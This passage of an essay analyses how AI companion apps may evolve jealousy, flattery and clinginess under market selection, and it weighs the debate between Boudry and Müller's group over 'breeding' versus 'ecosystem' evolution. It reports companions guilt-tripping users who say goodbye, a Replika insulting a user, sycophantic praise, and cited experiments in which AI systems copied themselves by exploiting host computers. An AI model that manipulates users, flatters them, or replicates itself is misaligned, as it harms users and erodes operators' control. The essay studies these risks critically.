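In this made-up example, the prompt adds 52 points and the tuning adds 9. The last figure is higher than the 64 per cent they would produce if their effects simply added up, so they also strengthen each other slightly. The sceptical friend's claim depends on the first cell. A figure of 3 per cent there would mean that training on human writing, followed by ordinary post-training, rarely produces jealousy by itself, while 40 per cent would mean that he was largely right. Even then, the word "girlfriend" might account for much of the jealousy, so the operator should repeat the test with a character described only as a friend.

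The Bing conversation suggests that the first cell isn't zero, and Replika's imaginary affairs probably do too, but neither shows how large it is. Both involve older models, and people remember them because they were startling. Estimates based on complaints could instead be too low, because users who enjoy a possessive partner have no reason to complain.

I expect the first cell to be fairly low for a current assistant model and higher for a model trained mainly on romantic role-play.

 

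There is little evidence so far that a companion would favor some users over others. The Replika taxonomy lists thirteen kinds of harm, and none of them is contempt for people who are poor or unattractive. The closest is verbal abuse, with 658 instances, including one in which a user asked Replika what it had learned about them and it answered, "You're a failure." Jealousy, sexual pursuit and making users feel guilty for saying goodbye are all ways of keeping a user, whoever that user is. A company that earns money from every subscriber has little reason to build a companion that turns some of them away, so an unemployed man is more likely to have trouble leaving a companion than to be rejected by it.

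## What designers and customers select for

A developer who didn't want the unemployed man's AI girlfriend to be possessive could leave jealousy out of her character description and train her to wish him a pleasant evening when he leaves. LeCun's view that designers decide what a machine wants implies that this would be enough. It may be enough for a single product, since Flourish never tried to keep anyone from leaving in the farewell study. But companies continue to change a companion after its release and tend to keep the changes that customers respond to, so a trait the designers left out can come back.

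### How companions adapt to their users

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, start from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must differ, some must leave more offspring than others, and offspring must resemble their parents. These conditions don't require DNA, and they hold on an app where users write their own characters, because the characters differ, people imitate the popular ones, and the imitations resemble the originals. They also hold when a company tries two system prompts on different customers and bases the next version on the prompt that kept more customers.

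Small advantages add up quickly. Imagine that 1 character in 100 flatters its users more than the rest do, and that flattering characters leave 20 per cent more copies each week than ordinary ones. After *n* weeks, the ratio of flattering to ordinary characters is:

ratio = (1 / 99) × 1.2ⁿ

The two kinds are equally common after about 25 weeks, and after 50 weeks about 99 per cent of the characters are flatterers. This can happen without anyone planning or noticing it. Flattery spreads among companions where people enjoy it, much as white fur spreads among hares where there is snow. Companions thus adapt to their users' tastes, including any they inherited from their ancestors.

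Designers can still influence which traits are selected. Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which a breeder selects for a particular trait, from unconscious selection, in which people keep the animals they like best and gradually change the breed without meaning to. A company that reads conversations and rejects clingy replies is selecting methodically. If it only checks which version had longer sessions, it is selecting for session length without deciding which behaviour should increase it. *The sterile society* describes AI tools as "hyperselection engines", which detect what works from users' behaviour without a person having to identify it.

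### Attracting people without being attracted to them

Some orchids have flowers that look and smell so much like a female bee that male bees try to mate with them and end up carrying away pollen. The males' preferences shaped those flowers over many generations without giving the orchids any preferences about bees. Similarly, adapting an AI companion to human mate preferences gives it what people look for in a partner, but doesn't necessarily make it look for the same things.

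| | A companion adapted to the user's motive | A companion with the motive itself |
|---|---|---|
| Attraction | Has a beautiful avatar and seems to desire him | Gives better-looking users more of its attention |
| Status | Laughs at his jokes and asks for his advice | Tries to be admired, or to outrank his friends |

Designers and customers can favour companions that convincingly show desire, because most people want a partner who wants them. They can also favour companions that seem important, since a compliment from a famous surgeon means more to most people than the same compliment from a stranger. Both the desire and the importance would be role-play, even if the company had selected for them successfully.

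AI companions may still come to favour wealthy users. If one user spends £200 a month on gifts for his companion and forty others spend £5 each, a company that tunes its model to raise revenue gives that one man's tastes as much weight as those of the other forty combined. If the model can also see what people spend, it may learn to be warmer to big spenders because warmth towards them brings in more money. An unemployed man could then keep his AI girlfriend but get less warmth from her than a richer man would. This preference would come from the revenue target, not from evolution or from novels in the training data. It is only a possibility, but a company could test for it by hiding the spending data from the model and seeing whether the difference in warmth disappeared.

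### Whether selection would make companions selfish

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that competition among companies and armies already subjects AI systems to natural selection, which will make them selfish and power-seeking. If he is right, a companion could come to seek status for itself. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows, because the conditions don't specify who decides which individuals reproduce. Animals that put themselves first usually leave more offspring in the wild, but breeders usually don't breed dogs that bite people, which is why most breeds are friendly.

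Boudry and Friederich consider something domesticated if people control its reproduction. AI systems clearly meet this test, since developers decide which models to build and release, as OpenAI did with GPT-4 and GPT-5. But they warn that domesticated AI could still be dangerous, because people have also bred dogs to fight.

Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, who published a paper on "evolvable AI" in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026, find the comparison with dogs too comforting. They contrast "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, with "ecosystem" scenarios, in which systems compete without such control. One of their examples, which Boudry recounts in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, is Tierra, a digital world where programs compete for memory and processing time. Parasites and deception evolved there without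 anyone designing them.

Müller and colleagues object that farmers select for traits like milk yield and the size of corn stalks, which hardly affect whether they can control a cow or a crop, whereas developers select AI systems for intelligence, which may well affect control. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the researchers want people to keep complete, centralised control over the "reproduction" of AI systems. An app where anyone can copy and alter a character lacks that control. Boudry replies that medieval farmers had no central plan for their crops either, and that breeders with many different aims are less likely to converge on one selfish type. This reply is weaker for companions, because most of the people selecting them like to feel admired, even if they disagree about hair colour and hobbies.

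Müller and colleagues argue that even if a developer breeds a docile model, the platforms that use it may select for engagement and so bring "selfish" traits back. Boudry answers that this is still breeding by humans. Tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive, he notes, and the harm came from their pursuit of profit, so calling the product selfish explains nothing. He seems right that "selfish" is the wrong word, since a companion that keeps a user talking until two in the morning makes money for its operator and doesn't need to want anything itself. But the comparison with tobacco assumes that the company knows which traits it is selecting for, and a company that tracks only session length may not.

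Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, adds that a language model has no stake in whether its deceptions succeed, because its future spread doesn't depend on them. He compares such deception to a model's professions of undying love, which show only the appearance of romantic feeling. I think companions do have such a stake. If users believe one version's declarations of love, they renew their subscriptions, and the company bases the next version on it. If they protest loudly enough when the company plans to retire that version, it may outlast a better replacement. Selection could favour traits that help a version last, even if the version doesn't want to survive and the company would prefer to be rid of it.

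Companion markets therefore meet some of the conditions for self-serving traits and not others.

| Condition | Do companion markets meet it? |
|---|---|
| Versions differ and pass on their traits | Yes, through prompts, tuned models and characters that users copy |
| Success depends on spreading, whatever people intended | Partly. Companies choose what to measure, but not always the behaviour that raises it |
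| Systems copy themselves without permission | No. Operators and users do the copying |
| The trait builds up over many generations without anyone removing it | Unlikely for behaviour that causes a scandal, but quite possible for flattery |

The third condition matters most for a motive that works against the operator. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting and others in which they did so by exploiting weaknesses in the host computers. They concede that evolution didn't produce this ability, but argue that the ability could let uncontrolled evolution begin. A companion that can only send messages can't copy itself this way. One that could also run programs and rent servers would be closer to the case that worries them. Boudry agrees that people should ban the release of self-replicating agents.

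Rana and Singh (2026) reasonably complain in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators can't apply the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until it is measurable. For companions, one useful measure might be the share of changes that a company adopts because a metric went up, without anyone having read the conversations.

### What users respond to

Evolutionary mismatch occurs when a response that once served an animal well fails in new surroundings. *AI and the coming mental health zombie apocalypse* gives the example of green sea turtles, which eat plastic bags because, for millions of years, anything that looked like a jellyfish was food. People similarly tend to treat whatever seems conscious as conscious, which was a safe assumption until machines could hold a conversation. In *Artificial Intelligence, Fundamental Motives, and Evolutionary Mismatch*, Lim,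 Yong and Tan (2025) list status, affiliation, and finding and keeping a mate among the basic human social motives. An AI companion can supply cues for all of these at once.

A 2026 review by Désirée Popelka, Renzo Bianchi and Bruno Lemaitre applies this kind of reasoning to the "girlfriend experience", a service that simulates a romantic relationship. *Study explores how virtual "girlfriend experiences" tap evolved relationship motivations* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2026) summarises how the service began with escorts, moved to subscription sites such as OnlyFans and has now reached AI companions. Each step made it cheaper and easier to get. The review attributes the appeal to sexual variety, youth and good looks, companionship, and control over how the partner behaves. With an AI companion, only the user chooses, because the companion can't turn anyone down as an escort can.

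This fits the idea that companions adapt to evolved tastes, but it doesn't test it. The reviewers say that much of their evidence is indirect. A man may pay for a beautiful avatar because he inherited a taste for beauty like hers or because he learned it from advertisements. Selection among products would work the same way in either case, since it responds to whatever tastes customers have. To find out which tastes matter most, an operator could vary a companion's looks and attentiveness separately and see which change kept more users.

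De Freitas puts more weight on attachment, the bond a child has with a parent or one partner has with another. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions* sets out the argument of his May 2026 paper. People who are attached to someone try to stay close to them, feel distress when separated, turn to them for comfort, and draw enough security from them to go out into the world. De Freitas finds signs of all four among companion users. In a study of 14 Replika users, people fitted the app into their lunch breaks and bedtimes. In another, users rated themselves closer to their Replika than to anyone except a family member, while users of a general-purpose assistant ranked it below their human relationships.

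He calls companions "hyper attachment objects" because they answer at once, affirm users steadily and almost never reject them. Companions also seem to need care in return, so users may feel responsible for a companion's feelings and find it unkind to log off. That would help explain why an app might plead when a user says goodbye. The farewell experiment was too short to test this kind of bond.

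A 2026 review in the journal *Addictive Behaviors Reports* expresses doubt that such bonds are true attachment. The doubt is reasonable, since opening an app every night before bed could be a habit, and people also get upset when they lose a game account they have spent years on. The fourth sign is the hardest to explain as habit. If the unemployed man went to more interviews when he knew he could talk to his companion afterwards, and fewer when the app was down, he would seem to be drawing security from the relationship. Fourteen people's daily routines can't show this. Whether the bond is attachment or habit matters a great deal for helping someone who wants to stop, but a company that copies whatever keeps people using a companion will copy it in either case.

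### Praise for a cover letter

The man has written a cover letter and asks his companion whether it is good enough to send. About half of his letters are good, so before he hears the answer, the probability that this one is good is 0.5. Bayes' rule gives the probability after praise:

P(good | praise) = P(praise | good) × P(good) / P(praise)

A companion that praises every letter leaves him where he started:

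(1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) = 0.5

If it praises 80 per cent of good letters and 20 per cent of weak ones, its praise tells him something:

(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8

The same calculation works for other habits of praise, and for what he should conclude when the praise doesn't come.

| What the companion praises | Chance the letter is good, after praise | After no praise |
|---|---|---|
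| Every letter | 0.50 | Never happens |
| Half of all letters, at random | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 80% of good letters, 20% of weak ones | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 95% of good letters, 80% of weak ones | 0.54 | 0.20 |

To be useful, a companion needs a standard for praise and enough skill to tell which letters meet it. One that praised letters at random would seem hard to please but be no more useful than one that praised them all. The companion in the last row flatters most of the time but sometimes withholds praise from a bad letter. Its praise is nearly worthless, but he should take its silence seriously.

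A customer who asks a companion about a letter he wrote has to know how readily it gives praise before he can rely on its answer. A companion gives up almost nothing by praising him, so its praise can't be believable the way a costly signal is. Somebody would have to test the companion on letters whose quality they already knew.

Uninformative praise can still be pleasant. A mother who tells her son that he will find a job soon isn't estimating his chances, and he doesn't think she is. A man who has just lost his job may need that reassurance more than criticism of his writing. But a companion can be glad to hear from him and still tell him that his second paragraph is weak, as his friends presumably do. The argument for standards applies to the companion's judgements of his work and conduct, not to its affection for him.

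### Why the standards needn't resemble mate choice

Some customers might also want a companion that is choosy about partners. When a woman agrees to go out with a man, part of his pleasure comes from knowing she could have said no. He can't get that from an AI girlfriend that accepts everyone, though one that sometimes rejected users might seem to offer it.

What a man learned from being accepted by an AI companion would depend on her criteria. If she turned away men with low incomes, he would learn that his income was high enough, which he already knew. Unlike a person, who gives up other partners to choose him, a companion gives up nothing, so copying human standards would bring in the snobbery without the sacrifice that makes being chosen matter.

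Kindness is one standard in human mate choice worth borrowing. In Walter and colleagues' 45-country survey, both men and women put it above looks and money. A companion that objected when the man was cruel about his former colleague would be applying this standard. People also apply it to friends and teachers, so designers could give it to a companion without simulating a mate preference.

The public may prefer this as well. In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Interaction*, Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues asked 432 American adults to imagine relationships between two people, or between a person and a superintelligent AI, and to rate how each party should behave. Participants often resisted applying the norms of romance and care to the AI. They also wanted the human to have at least as much authority as the AI in nearly every relationship, even when the human was the student and the AI the teacher.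 People with these views might accept an AI's comments on a cover letter but resent its judgment of whether they deserved a girlfriend. Companion users could feel differently, though, and a product adapts to its users.

### When users prefer flattery

The obvious objection is that nobody will pay for an honest companion if a flattering one is available. The philosophers Joel Krueger and Lucy Osler, in an article that Science 2.0 republished from The Conversation, say that evidence suggests users prefer sycophantic models, though they name no study. They think AI partners offer devotion, and they borrow Simone de Beauvoir's idea that a person who receives total devotion becomes an idol, safe in being adored but never really known or challenged. They may be right, but many people would still be happy to be adored in this way.

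Boudry and Friederich are more hopeful about customers in general. They point out that competition made flying safer, because passengers care about safety and airlines advertise their records. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed Pan Am's poor security, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Companies also correct chatbots that embarrass them. *The Selfish Machine* (Boudry 2025) gives the example of a chatbot that tries to persuade a journalist to leave his spouse.

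Customers can only select for what they can see, and they rarely see the harm that flattery does. Passengers can't overlook a plane crash, but a man who sends out a weak letter because his companion praised it gets a polite rejection that doesn't mention the companion. He may even go back to it for consolation. The aviation example therefore gives little reason to expect that the market will produce honest companions by itself.

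A company could make the effects of honesty easier to see by asking for ratings later. Right after a conversation, a job seeker might give a flattering companion five stars and an honest one three. A month later, after the honest companion's advice has got him an interview, he might reverse the ratings. The company could tune its companions on the later ratings, although these would take longer to collect and would partly reflect luck. Some users would still prefer flattery after a month, and a setting for encouragement or criticism would at least let them choose for themselves.

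A company that did this alone would risk losing customers to rivals who kept flattering them. The abstract reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI* proposes changing selection pressures so that deception no longer gives an advantage. For companions, outside testers could send every app the same hundred cover letters, half good and half weak, and publish how often each app praised each kind. Some customers would use the results to find the biggest flatterer, but they would know that its praise was little evidence of good work.
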